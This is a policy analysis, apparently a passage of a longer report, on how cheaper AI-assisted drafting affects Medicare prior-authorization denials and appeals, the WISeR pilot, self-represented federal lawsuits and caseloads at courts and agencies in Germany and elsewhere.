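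Denial rates can mislead because insurers require approval for different services. UnitedHealth and Elevance each denied about 13 requests for every hundred members, but UnitedHealth's denial rate was 12.8 percent and Elevance's was 4.2 percent because Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one. If an insurer used AI to drop its approval requirement for routine care, its denial rate would rise even if it denied no more requests than before.

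The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined post-acute care separately in two companion audits. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers for skilled nursing facility care in June 2024. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers requests for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines the results. The table converts these results to outcomes per thousand requests.

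| Per 1,000 requests | Denied | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 77 | 9 | 7 | 68 |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 120 | 22 | 21 | 98 |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 540 | 167 | 72 | 373 |
| Long-term care hospitals | 650 | 234 | 84 | 416 |

The nursing-facility figures also allow a rough test of naviHealth, which handled half of those requests. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent where insurers did their own reviews and 9 percent at other contractors. Appeals reversed 97 percent of its denials. These are poor results for naviHealth, but its denial rate was only about 1.3 to 1.6 times the other two groups' rates, far below sixteen times. Individual insurers varied much more, from 0.4 to 23 percent. The auditors suggested that contractors may lack training and oversight, but did not measure the effect of software.

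Official figures can also change as people repeat them. The senators' letter puts Humana's denial rate for rehabilitation hospitals at 72 percent, but MedCity News (2026) reports 72 percent for long-term care hospitals and 54 percent for rehabilitation hospitals.

### What happens if everyone appeals

About 3.6 million of the 2024 denials went unappealed. If AI made appealing nearly effortless and patients appealed all of them, insurers would receive almost nine times as many appeals as they did. If each appeal cost $5 to draft and $50 to review, the additional appeals would cost about $200 million a year, less than the $320 million that insurers might save by reviewing requests faster.

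The benefit of those appeals would depend on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, which the 80 percent success rate doesn't measure. In 2022, an audit by the inspector general found that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's rules, according to Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests in 2024.

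Appeals reversed about 380,000 denials. If all of those were wrong from the start, about 150,000 of the 530,000 wrong denials remained. But KFF notes that some initial requests may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. If that was true of every successful appeal, all 530,000 remained. Appealing every denial would then cost between $370 and $1,300 for each wrong denial corrected. That is cheap for a patient who needs a nursing-facility stay, for which traditional Medicare paid $16,000 on average in 2023, but expensive for a minor scan.

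Insurers would decide appeals differently if they received nine times as many. KFF notes that an insurer may prefer to reverse a denial because the next stage is an independent review, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. Reversing denials costs insurers little while appeals are rare. In the nursing-facility example, an insurer that reverses 21 denials still keeps the other 99. If patients appealed all 120 and the insurer reversed them at the same rate, only six denials would stand, and reviewing the requests would hardly be worthwhile.

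An insurer in that position could approve more requests at the start, which would save resources on both sides and spare patients the average delay of five or six days that the auditors found in post-acute care. Or it could defend its denials with longer letters and more expert opinions, which would lead to the costly contest in the models. The share of denials upheld on independent review would help show which was happening, because an insurer that had only learned to argue better would still lose there if its decisions were wrong.

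The share of denials that people appealed was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2023, although chatbots that could write a passable appeal were already widely available. Many patients may not have known they could appeal, or may have been too ill to think of it. Services such as Claimable, which draft appeals, help only the people who find them.

### How Medicare's pilot works

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, had rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need advance approval to be assured that Medicare will pay for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot runs through 2031.

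A different technology company reviews requests in each state. The clinic uploads medical records to the company's website, and software approves requests that clearly meet the criteria. A clinician must review every denial. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lets the companies choose their own AI tools.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, but pays Medicare's regular contractors the cost of their reviews (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). If the share is 10 percent and an injection costs $1,000, for example, the company earns $100 if it refuses the request and the injection never takes place. It earns nothing if it approves the request or the doctor wins an appeal.

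CMS cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on speed and accuracy, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group. In the example, that lowers the $100 to between $90 and $95. The appeals rule also does little to deter wrong denials while appeals are rare. In traditional Medicare's older authorization programs, doctors and patients appealed 6.4 percent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment for about two denials in a hundred. If easier drafting led doctors to appeal every wrong denial, the company could no longer profit from those denials, so more appeals might improve companies' initial decisions.

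### Delays, denials and the agency's defense

The pilot's first months went badly. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours driving to and from a clinic to get one injection because he learned about the new requirement only when he arrived. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, answers at the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days, compared with three days for standard requests before the pilot. EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days.

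Many of these failures had little to do with AI. Hanson reports that New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, and that Ohio's website opened weeks late. According to EFF, the Ohio contractor had warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. In Arizona, Medicare refused to pay for some treatments the contractor had approved because the approvals lacked a tracking number.

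Some refusals look more like software errors. A Tulsa radiologist documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but reviewers cited numbness as the reason for refusing, according to the longer version of Tahir's story in Local News Matters. Doctors suspected that AI had invented the finding. The head of Oklahoma's contractor said he hadn't heard of any such errors. A hurried person could also make this mistake.

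CMS hasn't published a denial rate for the whole program, and contractors refer questions about it to the agency, according to Think Global Health. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more than it approved. In Texas, the contractor approved 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after a doctor's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The remaining 16 percent is about twice the Medicare Advantage denial rate but below the 22.9 percent that traditional Medicare's older programs denied in 2024. The older programs are the fairer comparison because they also focus on services that Medicare suspects are overused.

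CMS argues that the pilot protects patients as well as taxpayers. Spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years, and the inspector general had warned of fraud. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center responsible for WISeR, accepted that only a small share of providers commit fraud, waste or abuse. Starting in July, the agency planned to exempt doctors if the contractors approved at least 90 percent of their requests. In Oklahoma, the contractor says its software immediately approves 88 percent of the requests that the medical evidence supports. CMS also supervised the contractors, sending them letters that demanded corrections and threatened to withhold pay.

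However, prior authorization may be the wrong tool for controlling spending on skin substitutes. They account for most of the spending on WISeR services, and spending on them grew largely because of higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't directly change, according to the KFF analysis reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*.

In July, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a proposal to end the WISeR pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had voted in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but that bill stalled. The stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

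### What happened to treatment

In October, Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues published the first study of the pilot's effects. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country from 2024 through June 2026. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services that Medicare had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

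| Decline relative to other states | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | About 21% | About 9% |
| Other targeted services | 21% | 18% |

The decline may have been smaller in the second quarter because doctors had learned what the reviewers wanted, or because the contractors' systems had been repaired. Delays would produce the same pattern, because an injection postponed from March to April lowers the first quarter's figure and raises the second's.

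Medicare introduced prior authorization and AI together, so the study measures their combined effect. Human reviewers applying the same rules might have reduced treatment as much. To isolate AI's effect, CMS would have to assign some requests to reviewers with the software and others to reviewers without it.

Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Barnett added in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the extra work might do relatively little to change who gets care.

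As the effect fades, the paperwork costs more for each injection avoided. For a rough estimate, suppose clinics still send a hundred requests for every hundred injections they used to give, and each request costs the two sides a combined $60–80, as PHTI estimates. If 21 injections don't take place, the paperwork costs about $290–380 for each one avoided. If only nine don't, it costs about $670–890. PHTI's figures come from existing authorization systems, and good software could lower the costs. But the Washington hospitals that answered an April survey reported hiring staff to handle the new requests, and nobody has published the hours that clinics and contractors spend on WISeR.

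## Court records on AI-assisted lawsuits

Unlike most billing disputes, every federal lawsuit in the United States has a public docket, a dated list of what the parties filed and what the judge ordered. Researchers have examined millions of these entries to see what changed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Many more people now sue without a lawyer, and cases with lawyers on both sides have also become busier. The dockets don't record how much anyone spent on these cases.

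### Why cheaper legal work may not make winning cheaper

Curl and colleagues separate the inputs of legal work, such as lawyers' hours, from its outputs, such as motions and contracts, and from outcomes, such as a settled dispute. Clients pay for inputs and outputs because they want outcomes. But a good brief helps a client only if it is better than the opponent's, so when AI makes both sides more productive, the same result takes more work, as in the contest model.

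Curl and colleagues also answer people who welcome the extra work because it might make decisions more accurate. They argue that litigants sometimes win by making a case expensive for the opponent, since the side with higher costs usually accepts a worse settlement. Their main example is digitized discovery. Even when the extra work improves the arguments, the improvement may be worth less than the time the judge spends on it.

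They find a weaker version of the pattern in contracts. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, though some of the added pages may address real risks. Estate planning usually involves no opposing party, so AI could simply make it cheaper.

The argument includes two other bottlenecks. One is that states forbid people who aren't lawyers to apply the law to someone else's situation. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to explain New York's check-box form for debt cases, the one that asks about laches. A federal judge protected the plan, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2025. Nobody knows whether a chatbot that gives the same help breaks the rules, and that uncertainty may discourage companies from offering one, but so far it hasn't stopped people from asking general-purpose chatbots.

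Even if documents cost nothing, the time people need to make decisions would be the last bottleneck, because a judge has to understand the case. Curl and colleagues cite a rough prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Judges would then take longer or leave more of the work to assistants, as some courts did when debt suits overwhelmed them.

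### Whether AI helps poorer litigants catch up

One objection is that AI doesn't help both sides equally. Shah and Levy argue in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI adds little for lawyers, who already write adequate documents, but a lot for people who could barely write a complaint. If so, AI should narrow the gap between people who can afford lawyers and people who can't.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord are fighting over $10,000. A persuasive page takes $100 worth of the tenant's time, but the landlord's lawyer can produce one for $20. The formula used earlier gives the tenant a 17 percent chance of winning and combined spending of about $2,780. If AI lowers the costs per page to $10 and $5, the tenant's chance doubles to 33 percent, but combined spending rises to about $4,440 and the total number of pages rises from 83 to 667.

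The landlord used to win cheaply because the tenant could hardly fight back. Narrowing the gap between the two sides' ability to argue a case can therefore make disputes both fairer and more expensive. The gap could widen again if companies buy better AI tools than the free ones their opponents use.

### More people suing without lawyers

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. They counted pro se cases, in which at least one party has no lawyer.

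| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Plaintiffs account for the whole increase. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. We would expect this if drafting became easier, because people choose whether to sue but not whether they are sued. Cases in which everyone has a lawyer didn't become rarer, so most of the new suits are probably ones that lawyers would not otherwise have filed.

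Shah and Levy also divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before 2022. The "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, while the "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex one. They attribute this to AI being most useful where a case depends mainly on a well-organized written complaint.

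Part of that contrast comes from the different starting shares. If the number of pro se cases doubles and nothing else changes, a share of 30 percent becomes 46 percent, but a share of 4 percent becomes less than 8. The docket figures imply that pro se cases per court grew at similar rates in the two groups, by about 88 percent in the simple group and about 80 percent in the complex group. Most of the additional cases were simple ones because the simple group was much larger to begin with.

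Suits in Vermont may explain some of the growth in complex cases. Pro se suits there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their overdue applications. The writer of one widely shared online guide had Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and paid a lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and Levy consider these suits legitimate because each person has a real application pending. But if the agency decides the same number of applications as before, each successful suit moves one person up the line by making others wait longer, and the legal work produces no overall benefit.

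### What the 158 percent increase combines

Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries from 54 of the 94 federal district courts to the case records. Those 54 courts handle about 80 percent of pro se cases. Pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 generated 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI.

That figure reflects both more cases and more activity in each one. Entries per pro se case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases rose by about 87 percent. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that filings within these cases more than doubled, which is true of the total but not of the number per case.

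The number of docket entries doesn't measure pages or hours, because an entry can be a sixty-page motion or a two-line order that moves a hearing. Plaintiffs, their opponents and judges all add entries. The number of entries per case grew by far less than the fourfold increase at which AI began to waste resources in the earlier contest example. But that example assumed that drafting had become ten times cheaper for everyone, and it left out new disputes.

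Cases in which everyone has a lawyer also became busier, going from 18.2 entries per case to 22.5. This increase is smaller than the one in pro se cases, but it adds more entries in total because there are many more cases with lawyers. If there are about 190,000 of them a year, and the 54 courts are typical, they now generate about 800,000 more entries a year than before. Pro se cases generate fewer than 600,000 more, even counting all the new suits, so they may account for less than half of the extra activity.

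Lawyers' use of AI is one possible reason, and a change in court practice that affects every case is another. If that change would have raised pro se activity by the same proportion, only about a 12 percent increase per pro se case could be due to AI.

### Correcting for unfinished cases

Recent lawsuits are hard to compare with old ones because many haven't ended. Shah and Levy give the example of two equally common kinds of case, one lasting six months and the other eighteen. Old cases average a year. Of the cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones have finished, so averaging the finished cases would make courts look twice as fast as before.

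They correct for this by keeping only cases filed at least 180 days before the data end and comparing what happened in the first 180 days of each, so every case has the same amount of time to finish. However, they learn little about slow cases, which may include many of the strongest claims.

On this measure, pro se cases end as quickly as they did before the pandemic. The mix of outcomes among those that end within 180 days has changed only a little.

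| Outcome of pro se cases that ended within 180 days | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | 23% |
| The pro se party lost | 19% | 13% |
| The pro se party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims, the share of dismissals should have risen more than this. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. But Levy told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that pro se litigants still very rarely win, and that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice.

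### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. This suggests that the detector seldom mistakes a person's legal writing for a machine's, but it doesn't measure how much AI writing the detector misses. Pangram flagged 1 percent of complaints in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be about 13 to 24 percent.

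Even so, they don't claim that AI caused the surge in lawsuits. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without them to use as a comparison. Their evidence is the timing. The pro se share hardly moved for two decades, through a recession and several waves of litigation, and then rose by half in three years. In all but six states, pro se filings in fiscal 2025 also exceeded the highest yearly total from before AI.

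That makes a purely local cause unlikely, but a national one, such as immigration policy, could still contribute. Immigration policy will also make newer figures harder to interpret. Colorado's chief federal magistrate judge expects the court's civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026 and blames both AI and a wave of petitions from detained immigrants, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026).

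### A second study finds more dismissals

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examined about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. The share with a self-represented plaintiff was 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent after. These figures are almost the same as Shah and Levy's, but partly by coincidence, because Cohen-Sasson's later figure averages nearly three years and theirs covers one. Both studies also use largely the same court records, so they don't independently confirm each other.

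Cohen-Sasson adds that the share rose gradually after ChatGPT came out, with no immediate jump. Its growth went from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about three points a year, which fits a tool that people adopt over time. The share fell in immigration cases, so those cases can't explain the overall increase in this study.

Cohen-Sasson also had the text of 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights and certain other cases, and flagged a complaint as resembling AI writing if it scored high on a combination of even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favor. Among complaints written without a court form, the flagged share was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release. If these additional flagged complaints alone explained the 38 percent rise in activity per case, each would need nearly four times the usual number of docket entries. It seems more likely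 that many people use AI in ways a detector can't identify, or that something else also made cases busier.

The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, about 6.0 per thousand words compared with 4.4 for the others, but judges dismissed more of them, 61.1 percent compared with 53.6 percent. Nearly half ended before the defendant had answered. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots supply citations more readily than the specific facts a federal complaint needs, that easier drafting brings in weaker claims, and that chatbots encourage people by agreeing with them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

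The gap in dismissals may be smaller than it looks because the comparison covers only cases that have ended. AI writing became more common over time, so flagged complaints are probably newer on average, and a new case that has already ended was likely dismissed early. Applying Shah and Levy's 180-day window to the same complaints would show how much of the gap remains.

The two studies are compatible even at face value. About one in six of the closed cases had a flagged complaint, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only a little more than one point.

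### What defendants and their lawyers do

Even a hopeless complaint costs the defendant money to answer. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that employment suits filed without a lawyer rose by 49 percent in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers for mortgage servicers, which collect loan payments, describe complaints full of invented citations and discredited arguments. Checking an invented citation takes a lawyer longer than it takes a chatbot to produce one, because the lawyer has to search for the case before telling the judge that it doesn't exist.

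These lawyers earn money from the suits they complain about, and none of these sources gives a total for what clients pay. Federal courts received about 19,500 more suits from self-represented plaintiffs in fiscal 2025 than in an average year from 2015 to 2022. If each costs the defendant $10,000, which is a guess, the additional defense cost is about $195 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $25.7 billion that hospitals and doctors spend on adjudicating claims. The estimate leaves out state courts, which handle more than 90 percent of civil litigation.

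Lawyers use AI too. The archive from which Shah and Levy drew their 1,600 complaints contains relatively few cases in which people represent themselves, so much of the AI text they found may come from law offices. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, from both lawyers and people representing themselves. According to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*, a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer $999.99, one cent less than the amount that requires a report to the state bar, over several such motions.

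Invented citations show only careless use of AI. A lawyer who uses AI to file three good motions instead of one, and checks everything, adds more to the cost of a case but won't be fined for it.

### State courts and other countries

Stanford University researchers made the first attempt to measure AI writing in state trial courts. They found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). They adjusted their method because ordinary detectors struggle with legal boilerplate. The result isn't comparable with Shah and Levy's 18 percent, which comes from a different detector and different courts, and it doesn't show whether people file more suits than before.

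Shah and Levy expect a larger surge in state courts, where suing is simpler and the filing fee is usually about half the federal $405. But the surge could instead be smaller where a plaintiff only has to fill in a short form, because drafting was never much of a barrier there and AI would make less difference.

Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by people representing themselves in fiscal 2025–26, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). This 80 percent rise is steeper than any in the American totals, but the court's figures don't link it to AI, and one court's count can change for many reasons.

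In 2013 the British government began charging up to £1,200 to bring an employment tribunal claim, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mostly kept out weak claims, the remaining claimants should have won more often. The UK Supreme Court, which struck down the fees in 2017, found no basis for thinking that only the stronger claims had survived. By analogy, if AI makes filing easier, it might increase both strong and weak claims. The analogy is loose, because people who can't pay a fee aren't necessarily the people who can't write a claim. Nobody seems to have separated AI's effect on these tribunals from the effects of changes in employment law and the job market.

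### How judges have responded

Some federal judges call AI-written filings an "existential threat" to the courts but acknowledge that AI could also open the courts to more people, according to *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, sees invented cases and quotations but also better-drafted complaints, according to The Executive Brief.

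The records don't yet show courts slowing down. But judges and their staff could be keeping up by working longer or giving each case less attention, and neither would appear on a docket, so stable case lengths are weak evidence against the judges' complaints. Lawyers could test whether decisions have become more hurried by grading a random sample of rulings from before and after 2022 without knowing the dates.

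Judges have mostly responded with rules and penalties. Courts or bar associations in 38 states have issued policies, rules or guidance on how legal professionals may use AI, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. Courts disagree about whether filings should disclose the use of AI. The federal court for northern Texas requires a statement on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's court system discourages such requirements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that New York holds people without lawyers to the same duty as lawyers to vouch for what they sign, although there seems to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI's legal writing.

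Penalties for false citations make careless filing more expensive without keeping careful people out of court. They do less about documents that are accurate but pointless, because someone has to read an argument before deciding that it is frivolous. Three Florida appeal judges criticized a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

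Judges can also use AI to read. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of federal judges have tried AI at least once, but Shah and Levy report that guidance from the federal judiciary forbids them to draft opinions with it. Los Angeles judges have a contract for an AI clerk called Learned Hand. Two of them told colleagues that it might later help with petitions from prisoners who say racial bias affected their convictions, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (Route Fifty, 2026). A misreading in such a case could keep someone in prison, a much greater harm than a slow docket.

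### Telling unmet need from weak claims

Colbert (2026) argues in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* that most people who represent themselves do so because they can't afford a lawyer. AI can reduce the time a lawyer needs to help them. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* describes a client at a San Francisco legal clinic who had AI summarize hundreds of pages. The clinic's lawyer then needed less than half an hour to tell him what to do next.

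In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the others, so habitual litigants don't seem to be the main users. The share of pro se plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived fell from 42 to 36 percent. If those rates apply to all pro se plaintiffs, about three-quarters of the additional ones paid the fee. They probably aren't the poorest people, but many could still be unable to afford a lawyer, and they presumably believed in their claims enough to risk $405, a belief that a chatbot may have encouraged.

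A dismissal doesn't settle whether a claim was weak, because judges also dismiss cases when the plaintiff chose the wrong court or left out a fact that any lawyer would have included. A legal clinic with too few lawyers could test this by using a lottery to decide which plaintiffs with AI-drafted complaints get a lawyer. If the plaintiffs with lawyers did much better than the rest, many of the claims were sound and the plaintiffs needed more than a well-written complaint. If having a lawyer made no difference, the claims were probably weak. Lawyers could also interview a random sample of plaintiffs and judge the facts without seeing what the chatbot wrote.

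Settlements are the hardest outcome to interpret. An employer that expects to pay $20,000 for its defense may offer $3,000 to end a baseless suit. If it offers $60,000, it probably expects to lose. The smaller payment only rewards the plaintiff for imposing costs, while the larger one may lead the employer to follow the law. Settlements more than doubled in Shah and Levy's data, but the data don't include what defendants paid, and the parties often agree to keep the amount secret. Liability insurers know the amounts and their own legal bills, so their files could show which kind of settlement has become more common.

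## Agency records on citizens' requests and firms' compliance

Like courts, tax offices, welfare agencies and data-protection authorities must read whatever people send them, and chatbots now help to write some of those letters. Banks also send governments millions of legally required reports a year. These agencies' records are patchier than court dockets. Many agencies count the documents they receive, but a count doesn't show who wrote a document or how long an official took to read it.

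### Eighty-four surges

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected cases of what they call agentic flooding, an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public body's capacity. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. To find cases, they first used a language model with web search to list 2,288 public services in 12 countries that might have had such a surge. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to send, the requests had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or a credible outside source had attributed the change to AI. After a researcher checked the cases, 84 in 11 countries remained.

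The number of requests rose in 60 percent of these cases, their complexity rose in 90 percent, and both rose in half. In 87 percent, people used AI to write text and did the rest of the process by hand.

These percentages describe only the 84 cases. Suppose AI doubles the applications to two agencies. One takes letters, and its staff notice invented court rulings and blame chatbots, so the case enters the dataset. The other takes a short online form, where a chatbot's answers look like anyone else's, so nobody mentions AI and the case is left out. A third agency gets more complaints because it cut a benefit, but its case is included because its director tells a newspaper that chatbots are responsible. The dataset also omits services where AI changed nothing, so 84 out of 2,288 isn't the share of services with a surge. The 90 percent figure is probably too high for surges in general, because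 officials tend to notice AI when they receive long, oddly fluent letters.

Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims and do not estimate how common such surges are. They argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. But officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and blaming chatbots is more comfortable than blaming their own decisions or staffing. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT's release.

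AI might also take some work away from agencies. Berlin's data-protection authority received 8,436 submissions in the first eleven months of 2025 and blamed chatbots for part of the increase, according to heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*. Only 2,644 were formal complaints, while 5,772 were requests for advice, such as how to get a company to delete personal data. A good chatbot could answer many of those requests.

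### Emergency applications in Germany

Germany's social courts decide disputes about unemployment, sickness and disability benefits and charge claimants nothing. A lawsuit usually takes months, so someone who can't wait may also apply for a provisional emergency order. The court grants it if the claim is more likely than not to be valid and the matter is urgent.

Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts largely attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. But according to the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, that figure covers only emergency applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia (*KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche*, 2026). Ordinary lawsuits there rose by 9.3 percent to 66,308, which was about a quarter below their 2018 level (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026).

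One court in the state has published much more detail, in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

| Duisburg social court | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lawsuits | 10,146 | 8,865 | 9,770 |
| Emergency applications | 861 | 705 | 1,080 |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 32.5 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| New cases per judge | 339 | 306 | 369 |

The court thinks that AI is largely responsible for the jump in emergency applications, most of which came in the second half of 2025. Many are from people without lawyers, are very long and cite rulings that don't exist. However, 2024 was an unusually quiet year. Emergency applications about the basic benefit for job seekers rose from 503 in 2024 to 728 in 2025, but there had been 1,273 in 2016. The court also mentions a cause unrelated to AI. A regional authority changed its policy on paying for kindergarten assistants, and most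 of the resulting disputes were emergency applications.

The court also lost judges, which accounts for about a third of the increase in cases per judge. The average lawsuit still got shorter, from 14.8 months to 13.65. If each of the 375 additional emergency applications took a judge four hours, they would take 1,500 hours in total, about one judge's working year.

In the state of Hesse, social-court cases rose by almost 20 percent in 2025 and kept rising in early 2026, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026). Across Germany, emergency applications against jobcentres, the offices that pay the basic benefit, rose by 125 percent from January to July 2026 compared with a year earlier. Lawsuits rose by 19 percent, and objections, which people send to the jobcentre before they sue, by 31 percent. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, takes the national figures from a lawyers' association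 and two groups that support benefit claimants. The groups blame harsher decisions by jobcentres.

Success rates could help show whether chatbots or harsher decisions are the main cause. If chatbots mainly brought in weak claims, claimants should win less often, and if jobcentres made worse decisions, claimants should win at least as often as before. About a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, according to figures Sell cites, but that was before most of the surge. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2 percent of the lawsuits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4 percent in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. That fits weaker claims, though the rate had already been falling since 2022, when it was 26.3 percent. The authorities gave way in another 1,403 lawsuits before a ruling, so the rate understates how often claimants got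 something.

Some AI-written applications can't help the claimant. Chatbots often fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before receiving unemployment benefit, according to Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, and some advise people to ask a court for an emergency order before they have applied to the jobcentre. The judge still has to read the application, and the claimant loses weeks. But a shortage of lawyers gives people a reason to use chatbots. There are 1,619 specialists in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary paper from the Bundestag (2026).

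In the same paper, the federal government says it has no concrete findings on a current increase in AI-written court filings. The states' justice ministers nevertheless called in November 2026 for measures against AI-written emergency applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to the newspaper taz. Saxony's minister, who describes complaints of up to 300 pages, is considering a fee for lawsuits, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). A fee would discourage some hopeless applications, but it could also deter the people who most need an emergency order, those whose money has already stopped coming in.

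### Information requests and property taxes

The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. A one-sentence request can oblige officials to search for documents, read them and black out whatever the law protects, so even a small rise in requests could cause a lot of work. Opposition politicians called the plan undemocratic, according to a *Guardian* headline that Schmitz and colleagues cite. The government's statement that AI caused the surge is weaker evidence than a similar statement from a court would be, because a government also has its own reasons to want fewer questions about its conduct, while a court has no secrets at stake in the claims it receives.

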